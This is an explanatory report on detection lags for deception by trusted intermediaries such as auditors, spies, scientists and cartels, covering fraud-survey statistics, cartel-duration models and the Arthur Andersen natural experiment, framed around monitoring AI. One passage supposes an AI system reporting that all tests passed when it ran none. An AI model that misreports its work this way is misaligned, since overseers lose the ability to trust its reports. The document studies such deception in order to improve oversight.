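# How Long Deception by Trusted Information Intermediaries Goes Undetected, and What That Implies for Monitoring AI

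## Trusted information intermediaries and the dates that define a detection lag

A trusted information intermediary is a person, body or system whose reports others act on without checking most of them. Auditors are the standard example. They give investors and banks an opinion on a company's accounts, and the banks rely on it when they lend. Officials and analysts with access to secrets brief ministers and commanders, who rarely see the underlying material. Informants tell police and intelligence services what happens inside groups they cannot enter. Scientists supply results to other researchers, doctors and funders, and forensic analysts tell courts what a sample contained. AI systems are now intermediaries too, because people act on the summaries, code and reports of completed work they produce.

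When an intermediary deceives the people who rely on it, the detection lag is the time from the first deceptive act to exposure. Known lags run from months to decades. Comparing them requires care because fraud examiners, counter-intelligence services and universities use different start and end dates.

### Why people rely on reports they do not check

Suppose checking a report costs $500, one report in a thousand is false, and acting on a false one loses the user $100,000. A check then saves $100 on average, less than it costs, so a sensible user skips it. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is only the user's estimate. If nobody checks, no false reports are caught, and the estimate stays low however many come in.

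Often the main obstacle to checking an expert is lack of expertise, not money. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a layperson who believes something on an expert's word. The layperson has not done the inquiry, may never be able to do it, cannot judge the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig gave the example of his own belief in relativity physics, whose mathematics he could not follow. He argued that such belief is still rational, because the layperson has good reason to think that the expert has good reasons, and because people who insisted on working everything out for themselves would end up with cruder beliefs. But the layperson's evidence is then about the expert, not the subject. Hardwig allowed that asking good questions might expose a few impostors, but only the more obvious ones.

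Consulting another expert helps only if that expert has separate access to the facts. *Depending on others for knowledge*, a Cardiff University blog post, gives the example of a patient seeking a second medical opinion, who does better to try another practice because doctors in the same clinic talk to each other. An independent check is a test of a report against evidence that the reporter neither supplied nor controls. A second auditor who reads the same forged invoices has not made an independent check, but could make one by writing to the supposed customers at addresses found without the company's help.

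### Deception, error, negligence and theft

A reporter deceives by giving others a false picture, either knowingly or with indifference to a known risk that it is false. This definition follows the approach of the US rule on misconduct in federally funded biomedical research (Office of Research Integrity, 2025). Under that rule, fabrication means making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Falsification covers manipulating materials or equipment, and changing or omitting data, so that the record misrepresents the research. The rule excludes honest error.

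It also excludes carelessness short of recklessness. According to the Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026), an investigating committee cannot call a researcher reckless just for departing from accepted practice or taking less care than they should have. The committee must show that the researcher knew of a risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism and was indifferent to it.

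Committees have to infer a researcher's state of mind because they cannot observe it. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) recommends asking whether the problem is isolated or part of a pattern, whether most of the errors pushed the data towards the researcher's hypothesis, and whether the researcher took reasonable steps to correct them. Investigators can also ask the first two questions about an AI system's output, even if they cannot determine what the system knows.

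*Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, Koester and colleagues, 2014) cites an earlier study that classed 73.6% of the events in a widely used US government database of corrected company accounts as unintentional errors. Anyone who measured lags on the whole database would mostly be measuring how long honest mistakes last, rather than deception.

Theft also needs to be separated from false reporting, because a cashier can pocket banknotes without submitting a false cash count. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about frauds that people committed against their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases, of which 90% involved stealing or misusing the employer's assets and only 6% involved falsified financial statements. In 11% of cases the perpetrator did not try to conceal the fraud. Most of the others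 forged, altered or destroyed records, so many thefts do involve false reports, but the overall figures mainly describe theft.

An auditor who certifies accounts without checking them is a harder case. In February 1924 the New York accountants Touche, Niven & Co. certified a balance sheet that gave a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., a net worth of about $1.07 million, but the importer was insolvent. One of its employees had added $706,843 of fictitious sales to the ledger, just below a total that the accountants' junior had already calculated. A lender had insisted on a certified balance sheet before advancing any money. It lost heavily when Stern collapsed the following winter, and sued the accountants. They replied that they had sampled about 200 invoices, but did not claim that the sample included any of the 17 behind the fictitious sales. They admitted that examining those 17 would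 have shown that further investigation was needed.

In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), Benjamin Cardozo wrote for New York's highest court that the lender, which had no contract with the accountants, could not recover for an honest blunder, even a negligent one. It could recover for fraud, which "includes the pretense of knowledge when knowledge there is none". The accountants had certified as a fact that the balance sheet agreed with the books. If they had never compared the two, they had claimed knowledge they did not have, and a sincere belief that the figures were right would not excuse them. The court held that a jury could find fraud on this evidence and ordered a new trial of that claim. In *State Street Trust Co. v. Ernst* (1938), the same court confirmed that accountants can be liable to outsiders without deliberate fraud, for instance for a reckless misstatement or an opinion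 based on such flimsy grounds that they cannot really have believed it.

An auditor who misses a forgery through careless examination is negligent, but one who certifies an examination that never took place has deceived, even if the accounts turn out to be correct, because the false claim is about the checking. An AI system that reports that all the tests passed when it ran none of them has deceived in the same way.

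An intelligence officer who secretly works for a foreign service fits the definition, but he deceives his employer first about his loyalty. His reports may be accurate for years, which keeps him trusted and close to the secrets he is selling. He only sometimes falsifies what he writes as well. The deception therefore starts when he begins hiding his second allegiance, and an employer who checked every one of his reports against the facts might find nothing wrong. Such a check can, however, expose an informant who invents his information.

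### Three dates and two periods

Three dates describe the course of a deception: the first deceptive act, the first warning, and exposure. The first warning is the earliest documented, specific and correct suspicion that reached someone able to act on it. Exposure occurs when those relying on the intermediary, or an authority acting for them, accept that it deceived them. The trigger is the event or check that leads directly to exposure.

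The detection lag runs from the first deceptive act to exposure. The first warning divides it into an unwarned period before the warning and a warned period after it. If no warning came, the whole lag is unwarned.

In an invented example, an analyst certifies a city's drinking water. On 1 March 2013 she starts recording results for samples she never tested. In June 2014 a colleague begins to wonder how she works so fast, but tells nobody. On 1 December 2015 he writes to the laboratory's director, listing four results dated on a day when the instrument was out for repair. When the director asks the analyst about them, she says she mistyped the dates, and he drops the matter. In February 2020 the city sends stored duplicates of her samples to an outside laboratory, whose results do not match hers. On 1 March 2020 the director and the city accept that she made up her results.

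The detection lag is 84 months, made up of an unwarned period of 33 months and a warned period of 51, so for well over half the lag the director already had the information he needed. The outside test was both the trigger and the first independent check. A cheap test of random duplicates in 2013 might have shortened the unwarned period. Shortening the warned period would have required a laboratory rule that someone other than the analyst must answer letters like the colleague's.

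His private doubts in June 2014 do not count as a warning, because they reached nobody. The federal research rule similarly defines an allegation as a disclosure brought directly to an official, and it goes forward only if it is credible and specific enough to point to possible evidence. Requiring a document guards against hindsight, since many people remember having had doubts once a deception is exposed. Cardozo warned in the Stern case that "the wisdom that is born after the event" makes people suspicious in hindsight, although at the time the accountants may have had no doubts about a client they had long known and thought well of.

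The start date is usually the least certain of the three. Investigators can date only the earliest act they can prove, and earlier acts may have gone unproven because the records no longer exist or nobody examined them. Because of legal limits, the period covered by an official finding may also start years after the deception did. The US research rule generally covers only misconduct within six years of the allegation, with exceptions where the researcher has kept using the false data or where public health is at risk. When several people deceive, each has a separate start date. The Stern employee's was 3 February 1924, when he made the ledger entry. If the accountants deceived at all over that balance sheet, theirs was 26 February, when they signed.

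### Where the clock stops

The end date causes most of the trouble in comparing one field with another. Suppose that in the water case a newspaper publishes the story in June 2020, police arrest the analyst in February 2021, and the laboratory withdraws the last of her false certificates in September 2022. The same deception then has any of these lengths:

| Clock stops at | Date | Months since first deceptive act |
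|---|---|---|
| Private suspicion | June 2014 | 15 |
| First warning | December 2015 | 33 |
| Exposure | March 2020 | 84 |
| Public exposure | June 2020 | 87 |
| Arrest | February 2021 | 95 |
| Formal correction | September 2022 | 114 |

Different fields tend to use different rows. ACFE's "duration" runs from the start of a fraud to its detection, as PropertyCasualty360's *Think fraud prevention is expensive* (2014) explains in its report on an earlier edition of the survey. The victim organisation often detects the fraud internally and may not disclose it. In the 2026 survey, organisations did not refer 46% of cases to law enforcement, and about a third of those organisations gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. Espionage cases, by contrast, tend to become public when the suspect is arrested, and investigators may have been watching the suspect for a long time by then.

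In science, the visible end point is often a formal finding or a retraction, and procedure alone delays this until well after the first serious doubts. Under the US rule, an institution has 90 days for a preliminary inquiry, or longer if circumstances warrant, and may make a finding of misconduct only after a full investigation. Five-year lags from a retraction database and a fraud survey therefore do not mean that the deceptions went undetected for equally long.

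The choice of end date can matter this much even within one field. Karpoff and colleagues traced the case of Computer Associates, an American software company that misreported more than $500 million in revenue between 1998 and 2000. A *New York Times* article revealed the practice on 29 April 2001, and the shares fell 8.8% that day, so many investors evidently believed it. Four standard databases all give later dates. A database of shareholder lawsuits puts the case 302 days after the article, the regulator's series of accounting enforcement releases puts it 998 days after, and two databases of corrected accounts put it about ten months and 1,488 days after. Using the last of these dates would add four years to the measured lag. *Proxies and Databases in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, 2017), a later version of the research with histories of 1,243 enforcement cases, reports that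 the databases miss the first public revelation by an average of 109 to 1,008 days, depending on the database.

A gap of a year or two between the figures for two professions may therefore come entirely from differences in record-keeping. Using the same kind of end date for every case removes the problem, but where the sources don't allow this, each figure should be accompanied by the end date used.

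### Median and mean

Detection lags are skewed, with most fairly short and a few very long. Suppose five deceptions last 4, 7, 12, 20 and 177 months. The median, the middle value when sorted, is 12 months. The mean is 220 ÷ 5 = 44 months, which is longer than four of the five. If the longest had lasted 297 months, the mean would rise to 68 months and the median would still be 12.

Real data are skewed in the same way. In the company cases that Karpoff and colleagues examined, the first date in the government database came after the public revelation by a median of 14 days and a mean of 187. Fraud losses are similarly skewed. ACFE reports a median loss of $104,000 per case and a mean of $1,457,000, fourteen times as much, even after limiting the influence of the most extreme cases.

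Which number to use depends on the question. The median describes a typical case, while the mean reflects the total time people spent relying on a deceiver. In the five-case example, a single deception accounts for four-fifths of that total, so someone who planned only for the 12-month case would ignore most of the exposure to false reports.

Published medians for the time to first warning and the time from warning to exposure also cannot simply be added to give a typical detection lag. Suppose three deceptions have unwarned periods of 1, 2 and 30 months, followed by warned periods of 30, 2 and 1 months respectively. Both sets of periods have a median of 2 months, which add up to 4, but the full lags are 31, 4 and 31 months, with a median of 31. Means can be added. In this example, both sets of periods have a mean of 11 months, and the full lags have a mean of 22.

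## Estimating the lag when only exposed cases can be counted

A list of known detection lags covers only deceptions that someone exposed. It leaves out, for example, a laboratory analyst who invented results for ten years and retired without being caught, or one who is still inventing them. Nobody can time those cases directly, but simple arithmetic with two quantities shows how their absence distorts the average lag. The detection rate is the chance per unit of time that someone exposes a deception still running. The detected share is the fraction of all deceptions that are ever exposed.

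### Deceivers who stop before anyone finds out

If the detection rate is constant at h per year and every deceiver continues until exposed, the share of deceptions still undetected t years after they began is exp(−ht). The median lag is ln 2 / h years, or roughly 0.69 / h, and the mean is 1/h. At a detection rate of 0.1 per year, the median lag is 6.9 years and the mean is 10. About 37% of the deceptions go undetected for more than ten years, and about 5% for more than thirty.

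Many deceivers stop before they are caught because they retire, die, change jobs or no longer need to lie. If they stop at a constant rate q, deceptions end at a combined rate of h + q. The detected share is then h/(h + q), and deceptions last 1/(h + q) years on average.

Exposed cases also last 1/(h + q) years on average, which is shorter than 1/h. An investigator can catch a deceiver in the tenth year only if the deceiver has not quit in the first nine, so quitting removes slow cases from the record. Suppose one third of deceptions are detected, and those last 2 years on average. The combined rate of detection and quitting is then 1/2 per year. Detection accounts for a third of that, or 1/6 per year, so the average deception would take 6 years to detect if no deceiver quit. Dividing the observed mean by the detected share gives the same result.

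People relied on a typical deceiver for 2 years. The 6-year figure measures how long the checks take to catch a deceiver who keeps going, so anyone planning for a deceiver with no reason to quit needs it.

Economists have studied the same problem in cartels, groups of companies that secretly fix prices. In *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* (2017), Harrington and Wei modelled cartels that each year have a constant probability of collapsing and a constant probability of being detected by the authorities. They proved that, under these assumptions, discovered cartels have the same average duration as all cartels, although earlier researchers had argued for a bias in either direction. They also showed that durations alone are not enough to distinguish the detection rate from the collapse rate. An observed mean of 2 years fits a detection rate of 0.5 with no collapses, in which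 case every cartel is detected, but it also fits a detection rate of 0.005 with a collapse rate of 0.495, in which case 99% escape detection.

Researchers and lawyers had often overlooked this. Bryant and Eckard's 1991 study of 184 American price-fixing convictions put the yearly chance of getting caught at 13% to 17%, and later authors used 15% to work out how large fines should be. Harrington and Wei pointed out that the figure is the yearly chance that a cartel ends for any reason, so it is only a ceiling on the chance of conviction. Harrington admitted making the same mistake. A brief to a US appeals court cited the 1991 study and a European one as evidence that more than two-thirds of conspiracies go undetected, but data on how long cartels lasted cannot show what share were never detected.

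The model also leaves out discoveries made after the deception has ended. If the analyst retires and a colleague finds her invented results five years later, the lag to exposure is longer than the deception. Harrington and Wei allowed for discovery when a cartel collapses, but not years afterwards. A company may confess at the collapse in return for leniency because it has no more cartel profits to protect. Where records survive the deceiver's departure, the detected share is higher and the observed lags are longer than the simple formulas give.

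### Deceptions that began recently

Right truncation occurs when a dataset omits cases that had not been exposed by the time it closed. Suppose 1,000 deceptions all began five years before the dataset closed, the detection rate is 1/6 a year, and each deception continues until it is detected. The dataset would contain about 565 cases with an average lag of 2.2 years, while the true average for all 1,000 is 6 years. The observed average is too low because the dataset leaves out the other 435 deceptions, all of which last more than five years.

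The distortion is worse for cases that began later. With the same detection rate, cases that began twenty years before the data closed would have an average observed lag of 5.3 years, and cases that began one year before would have one of about six months. A chart of average lag by starting year would slope steeply downwards, and a reader could easily conclude that detection had improved when the detection rate had not changed.

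The usual remedy is to compare each lag only with the lags that could have appeared for the same starting year. Harrington and Wei had records of American cartels discovered up to 2004, so a cartel formed in 2002 could appear only with a duration of one, two or three years. They therefore divided the probability of each observed duration by the total probability of all the durations that could have appeared for a cartel formed in the same year.

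This correction removes the bias but cannot supply the missing information. For their main estimate, Harrington and Wei used 224 cartels formed between 1960 and 1985, which had lasted 5.8 years on average. Nearly all of them had two decades or more to be discovered. When they used cartels formed between 1985 and 2004 instead, almost every combination of discovery and collapse rates fitted the data equally well. To find out why, they removed the 43 cartels that had lasted more than ten years from the older group, and the estimates became nearly as imprecise. Dropping every second starting year from that group removed more cartels (103) but made little difference. Most of the information about the rates came from the long-lasting cartels, which a dataset of recent cartels does not yet contain.

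### Snapshots and length bias

The way cases enter the record also matters. A snapshot of ongoing deceptions has length bias, meaning that its chance of including a deception is proportional to how long the deception lasts. If 10 deceptions lasting 1 year and 10 lasting 9 years begin every year, half of all deceptions are long. But on any given day 10 short ones and 90 long ones are running, so an investigator who checked everybody that day would find that 90% of the deceptions were long.

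The average deception in this example lasts 5 years. Those in the snapshot would have lasted 8.2 years on average if left alone, and the investigator interrupts them at an average age of 4.1 years. Counting deceptions as they end avoids the bias, because 10 of each kind end every year. The number running (100) equals the number starting each year (20) times the average duration (5 years), a relation that researchers use to estimate how many deceptions start.

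A new kind of check, such as a laboratory retesting its stored samples or a defector handing over a list of spies, produces a snapshot. The first cases to emerge include a backlog of old deceptions, so measured lags can rise just after detection has improved. Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, gives a further reason to expect this in cartels, drawn from earlier work by Harrington and Chang. When enforcement gets tougher, the least stable cartels never form, so those left to discover are longer-lived.

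### Deceptions that are harder to detect than others

In the examples so far, every deception had the same detection rate. Suppose instead that half are easy to detect, with a rate of 1 a year, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.1. After three years, 5% of the easy ones and 74% of the hard ones are still undetected, so about 94% of the undetected deceptions are hard ones. The average detection rate among undetected deceptions falls from 0.55 a year at the start to 0.16, even though no deceiver has become more skilful.

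A long clean record is therefore poor evidence of honesty. Suppose 10% of a group of inspectors deceive, and half of the deceivers are easy to catch and half are hard, with the same two detection rates. Each kind starts as 5% of the group. Among inspectors with three clean years, easy-to-catch deceivers are down to 0.3%, but hard-to-catch deceivers are still 3.9%. Among those with six clean years, hard-to-catch deceivers are still 3.0%. A clean record is no evidence that an inspector is free of a kind of deception that the existing checks cannot catch at all.

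Dividing the observed mean by the detected share also fails when some deceptions are harder to detect than others. Suppose both kinds of deceiver quit at a rate of 0.25 a year. Exposure then ends 80% of the easy deceptions, after 0.8 years on average, and 29% of the hard ones, after 2.9 years. Exposed cases last 1.3 years on average overall, and the detected share is 54%, so the division gives 2.5 years. The true average time to detection, had every deception continued, is 5.5 years. The estimate is too low because about three-quarters of the exposed cases are easy ones.

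Harrington and Wei found that discovered cartels have shorter lives than cartels as a whole when cartels differ in how easy they are to discover, but longer lives when they differ in how likely they are to collapse, because the least stable ones collapse before anyone finds them. In the 81 combinations of rates that they tried first, the error from treating discovered cartels' average life as the average for all was mostly below 20%, though it reached 34%. After fitting the model to the 224 real cartels, they estimated that the two averages were probably within about 10% of each other.

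That result offers limited reassurance about detection times, because Harrington and Wei compared the durations of discovered cartels with those of all cartels, many of which ended by collapsing. They did not estimate how long discovery would have taken without collapse. In the example above, exposed deceptions last 1.3 years on average, close to the 1.8 years for all deceptions, but the time to detection is 5.5 years. The range of assumptions Harrington and Wei allowed also excluded a group of cartels with almost no chance of either collapse or discovery. Such a group could make the true average much longer.

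### The Arthur Andersen experiment

Measuring the detected share requires an occasion when people examine some reporters of information much more closely than usual, but not others, as happened when the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed US companies, including Enron, the energy company whose accounting scandal broke in the autumn of 2001. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for problems before signing the accounts. Journalists also searched these companies for similar fraud, as did short sellers, who profit when share prices fall.

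*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compares former Andersen clients, which were under extra scrutiny, with the clients of other auditors. Suppose that 9% of companies in both groups are committing fraud, and that the extra scrutiny exposes all of it at former Andersen clients while ordinary checks expose a third of it elsewhere. Fraud then comes to light at 9% of former Andersen clients and 3% of the others. The researchers see only these two percentages, but dividing 3 by 9 gives the share of fraud that ordinary checks expose.

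The rate of exposed fraud in each group is P(fraud) × P(caught | fraud). If P(fraud) is the same in both groups, it cancels when we divide the other companies' rate by the former Andersen clients' rate. If P(caught | fraud) is also 1 for the former Andersen clients, the ratio is the chance of getting caught in ordinary conditions.

The sample included 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all based in the US and with more than $750 million in assets. A fraud counted if it began before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Because these frauds were already under way when Andersen unexpectedly collapsed, the later scrutiny could not have deterred anyone from starting them. Dyck and colleagues repeated the comparison with four measures of misconduct.

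| Measure | Cases exposed | Estimated chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud revealed through an auditor | 21 | 0.29 |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 |
| Shareholder lawsuits alleging securities fraud | 63 | 0.47 |
| Accounting enforcement releases by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 59 | 0.52 |

Their best estimate is 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.45. It pools the auditor-revealed frauds with the corrected accounts, because new auditors are most likely to find that sort of misconduct. It leaves out the lawsuits, some of which concern matters outside the accounts. Shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's, for example, for failing to disclose that much of its revenue came from fixing prices with Christie's, which a more suspicious auditor would probably not have discovered. It also leaves out the SEC's cases, because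 the SEC can pursue only some of the frauds it learns of and had little to gain from cases involving an audit firm that no longer existed. Pooling all four measures gives an estimate of 0.38.

Former Andersen clients do not appear to have been more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups over 1998–2000 on eight measures, including two scores that other researchers had designed to predict manipulation from published accounts, and Andersen clients were not significantly worse on any of them. Corrected accounts were slightly more common among Andersen clients, at 16.4% against 13.7%, but that difference, even if real, is far too small to explain a threefold gap in exposures. Earlier research had found more earnings manipulation among clients of Andersen's Houston office, which was close to Enron, but leaving out every company in Texas barely changed the results.

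Dyck and colleagues also reran the comparison for 2004–2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded. The ratio was 0.98 for enforcement releases and 1.12 for corrected accounts, so the groups looked alike. For lawsuits it was 0.63, but with only 53 cases that is statistically compatible with either no difference or a sizeable one.

The 0.33 is an upper bound if the extra scrutiny missed any fraud. In the invented example, if 12% of companies were committing fraud and the new auditors and others found only three-quarters of it, the exposed rates would still be 9% and 3%, but ordinary checks would have caught only a quarter of frauds instead of a third. Some misses are likely, since an estimated 25% of former Andersen clients kept the same audit partner, who moved to a new firm with the account. The Enron scandal probably also made other auditors more alert, which would have raised the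 comparison group's exposure rate above its normal level and pushed the estimate up further.

The estimate could also err in the other direction, because a new auditor anxious about Andersen's reputation might reject accounting judgements that another auditor would have let stand. The resulting corrections would count as hidden misconduct and make ordinary detection look worse than it was. Corrected accounts supply 168 of the 189 cases behind the best estimate, and many corrections fix honest errors, as Karpoff and colleagues noted of another database. Even the lawsuits concern only alleged fraud, because the companies settled before a verdict and no court established intent.

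The estimate also describes detection within a 25-month window, not over the lifetime of a fraud, so a fraud at another auditor's client that came to light in 2005 counts as undetected. Dyck and colleagues argue that the scrutiny did more than speed up discoveries that would have happened anyway, because former Andersen clients had about as many exposures as other companies in 2004–2006. Still, the share of frauds that ordinary checks eventually expose could be higher than a third. Their best-known result is that 10% of large US companies commit securities fraud in an average year (95% interval 7% to 14%). They obtained it by dividing the 3.4% of companies whose fraud eventually came to light by 0.33, so it is too high if ordinary checks went on finding frauds after the window closed.

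If 0.33 is the chance of detection within 25 months, the detection rate is about 0.19 a year and the average time to detection is 5.1 years, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 7.6 years. This calculation treats every fraud as equally detectable and ignores quitting. It also starts from the frauds under way in November 2001, which would have included more than their share of long ones. The similarity to the 6 years in the earlier example is a coincidence, because the 2-year mean there was invented.

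The estimate has also changed over time. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), an earlier draft, estimated that one quarter of fraud was detected and that one in seven large companies was engaged in fraud.

### Other methods and lower estimates

Ecologists use a different method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many animals they miss. If a pond contains 100 marked fish and the next netting brings up 10 of them, the chance of catching any one fish is about 10% per netting. Ormosi applied this method to 492 companies that the European Commission caught in cartels between 1984 and 2005, 94 of which were repeat offenders. The method assumes that a company caught in 1990 and again in 1995 could also have been caught in the years between, so the Commission's misses in those years can be used to estimate the chance of detection. The estimated chance of detection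 was below 20% in all but three years and often below 10%.

Ormosi treats these figures as upper bounds, because companies that the Commission never caught were presumably harder to catch. But if a company competed honestly between its two cartels, the method counts those honest years as failures of detection, which lowers the estimate. Ormosi also treats a yearly chance of detection as a lifetime one in concluding that less than one-fifth of all cartels are discovered. At 15% a year, a company that colluded for six years would have a 62% chance of getting caught. The method is of little use for spies or scientists, who seldom get their posts back after exposure and so can rarely be caught twice.

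Another family of methods accounts for the fact that researchers observe only detected misconduct. *The Importance of Separating the Probability of Committing and Detecting Misstatements* recommends estimating the two probabilities with separate, linked equations, known as a partial-observability model. If large companies correct their accounts more often, for instance, they may misstate them more often or may just attract more attention. Telling these apart requires a factor that affects either detection or the decision to cheat, but not both. Without one, the answer depends heavily on the mathematical form of the equations. Dyck and colleagues cite two such models, which estimate that 10–15% and 15% of companies commit fraud, compared with their own estimate of 10%.

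Some estimates of the detected share are far lower than a third. Zakolyukina's 2018 paper on deliberate breaches of US accounting rules, *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?*, models a chief executive who repeatedly decides how far to misstate the accounts. The executive gains by leaving while the share price is inflated and is penalized if the company has to correct its figures. According to Dyck and colleagues, Zakolyukina concluded that 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and that the chance of detection is 6%.

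*The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation* (Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues, 2020) fitted prediction models to a large set of enforcement cases and estimated that 22.3% of listed US companies are misrepresenting their finances in an average year in ways regulators could punish. The average violation lasts 3.1 years, so 7.2% of companies begin one each year (22.3 ÷ 3.1). Regulators eventually sanction 3.5% of those companies.

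The 3.5% assumes that the 3.1-year average also applies to unsanctioned violations. If the hidden ones raised the average to 6.2 years, only 3.6% of companies would start violating each year, and the sanctioned share would double to 7%. That would still be far below 33%, but much of the remaining gap comes from the researchers counting different things. Alawadhi and colleagues counted any violation that regulators could punish, and treated only an official sanction as detection. Dyck and colleagues would count a company as detected if its fraud came out in a newspaper and ended in a shareholder settlement, but Alawadhi and colleagues would not unless a regulator also sanctioned it.

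The choice greatly changes any corrected lag. If exposed cases lasted 2 years on average, a detected share of one half implies 4 years to detection, one third implies 6, and 3.5% implies 57. The same division gives 89 years with the figures from Alawadhi and colleagues, because sanctions by regulators end very few violations. Nearly all the rest stop for other reasons, including exposure by someone else, so the 89 years is not a forecast for any real company.

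## Employees, executives and auditors who falsified financial information

The largest current collection of detection lags comes from fraud examiners. For its 2026 survey, conducted online between July and September 2025, ACFE asked its members to describe the largest case of fraud against an employer that they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. ACFE received 10,276 responses, of which 2,402 were usable.

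Asking for the largest case probably lengthened the reported detection lags, because longer frauds tend to cause larger losses. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds that lasted six months or less and $1,115,000 for those that lasted more than five years. The survey also leaves out frauds for which investigators never identified a culprit.

### How long the frauds lasted

The median fraud lasted 12 months. The table's first two columns come from ACFE, and the third is the remainder after subtracting each share in turn.

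| Time to detection | Share of cases | Share still undetected afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months or less | 33% | 67% |
| 7–12 months | 23% | 44% |
| 13–18 months | 9% | 35% |
| 19–24 months | 13% | 22% |
| 25–36 months | 9% | 13% |
| 37–48 months | 4% | 9% |
| 49–60 months | 4% | 5% |
| More than 60 months | 5% | – |

If frauds came to light at a constant rate, a 12-month median would mean that half of those still running ended each year. The survey is close to that pattern, with 56% of the frauds coming to light in the first year, half of the remainder in the second and 41% of those left in the third. The slowdown is consistent with some frauds being harder to detect than others, although the later percentages are rough because the published figures are rounded.

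The table leaves out frauds that nobody caught, so its figures are not the chances of catching a fraud. The same omission misled the cartel researchers. If the longest group averaged seven years, the table implies a mean time to detection of about 18 months for the frauds that were caught. If only a third of such frauds came to light, as the Arthur Andersen experiment suggested for large companies, dividing by that share would give a mean of four and a half years. The true share of workplace thefts that come to light could be much higher or lower.

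The median time before fraud was detected in ACFE's surveys fell from 18 months in the 2016 survey to 12 in 2022 and has stayed there. This is weak evidence that employers have become quicker at catching fraud, because different examiners answered each survey and reported different kinds of cases.

### False accounts and senior staff

Financial statement fraud, in which someone deliberately misstates the organisation's accounts, lasted a median of 24 months, twice the median for all cases in the survey. It is the survey's closest match to deception by an intermediary, because lenders, investors and directors rely on the accounts, whereas most of the other cases are thefts.

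The 24-month figure comes from only about 140 cases, and in most of them the perpetrators also stole or took bribes. Just 1% of the survey's cases involved false accounts alone.

The other durations also suggest that false paperwork goes undetected for longer than missing cash. Thefts of cash on hand had the shortest median, at 9 months, perhaps because the next count of the till or safe can reveal the shortage. False expense claims had the second-longest median, at 18 months. A manager approving a taxi claim usually has only the employee's receipt to check, and nothing is visibly missing.

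Seniority made a similar difference. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, those by managers 14, and those by owners and executives 23. When ACFE asked examiners for the main weakness behind each fraud, they named override of controls about equally often at all three levels, in 19% to 20% of cases, so executives' greater power to override controls may not explain the difference. Examiners blamed a poor example from the top more often when the culprit was an owner or executive.

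Part of the gap may reflect the kind of fraud executives commit. Financial statement fraud occurred in 20% of cases from executive and upper-management departments, against 6% overall. The published figures do not separate the effect of rank from the effect of the type of fraud. Surprisingly, the median time to detection was 12 months whether one person, two people or a larger group took part. The larger groups caused about six times the loss of a lone perpetrator.

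### Whether controls shorten the lag

Tips led to the detection of 43% of the frauds. Employees provided 55% of those tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. Internal audit found 15% of the frauds and management review 13%. External auditors found 2%. The median duration varied with the method:

| How the fraud came to light | Median duration in months |
|---|---|
| Surveillance or monitoring | 6 |
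| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 7 |
| Account reconciliation | 8 |
| Tip, internal audit, management review, document examination or accident | 12 |
| Confession | 14 |
| External audit | 18 |
| Notification by police | 24 |

ACFE concludes that active methods can uncover fraud up to four times faster than passive ones. This figure compares surveillance, at 6 months, with police notification, at 24. Both groups are small, with 34 surveillance cases and 32 police cases in ACFE's analysis of losses by detection method. The two methods also catch different frauds. A camera over a till catches a cashier, while the police may find a bribed purchasing manager when they raid a supplier. By then the employer's reconciliations, reviews and staff have already missed the bribery, so the case would be old even if the police acted on the day they learned of it.

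ACFE also compared organisations that had a given control when the fraud occurred with organisations that did not:

| Control | Median months with it | Median months without it |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise audits | 8 | 16 |
| Data monitoring and analysis | 9 | 16 |
| Management review | 10 | 18 |
| Code of conduct | 12 | 18 |
| Hotline for reporting fraud | 12 | 17 |
| External audit of the accounts | 12 | 15 |
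| Employee support programmes | 12 | 12 |

Surprise audits may well halve the lag, but organisations that carry them out tend to have other controls too. Among organisations with at least 100 employees, 52% had surprise audits, compared with 16% of smaller ones. The figures were 58% and 17% for data monitoring, and 85% and 24% for hotlines. The difference in lag that the survey reports for each control therefore includes any effect of the other controls and any advantage of being large or well run.

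Two rows of the table give a rough test of how much this matters. Organisations with a code of conduct caught fraud six months sooner, although a code cannot detect anything by itself. It might encourage staff to report a colleague, but much of the gap probably reflects the sort of organisation that writes one. Employee support programmes, such as counselling for staff in difficulty, made no difference to the lag, even though they are also far more common in large organisations. Size alone therefore does not make every control look effective. The gaps for surprise audits and data monitoring are larger than the gap for a code of conduct, so some of their apparent effect is probably real.

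The comparison also omits frauds that were never detected. Suppose a company catches 50 blatant frauds after 6 months each and never catches 50 well-hidden ones. A new audit then catches the hidden ones after 24 months. The company now catches every fraud instead of half, but its average time to detection has risen from 6 months to 15. A control can look useless, or even harmful, in a survey of detected cases because it finds frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

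Outsiders rely on the external audit more than on any other control, and 83% of the victim organisations had one. Audits did poorly at detecting these frauds because auditors look for errors large enough to distort the accounts as a whole, and most thefts are too small to do that. Cases in which companies invented revenue or billions went missing are a fairer test of auditors.

### Auditors who vouched for false accounts

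An audit opinion can be wrong because the auditors accepted evidence that company insiders had forged, as happened at Satyam and Wirecard. It can also be wrong because the audit firm invented the evidence that it had done its work, as BF Borgers did.

| | Satyam | Wirecard | BF Borgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2003 or earlier | 2015 or earlier (alleged) | January 2021 or earlier |
| First warning | December 2008 | September 2016 | Not publicly known |
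| Exposure | January 2009 | June 2020 | May 2024 |
| Trigger | Chairman's confession | Banks disowned the confirmations | Regulator's investigation |
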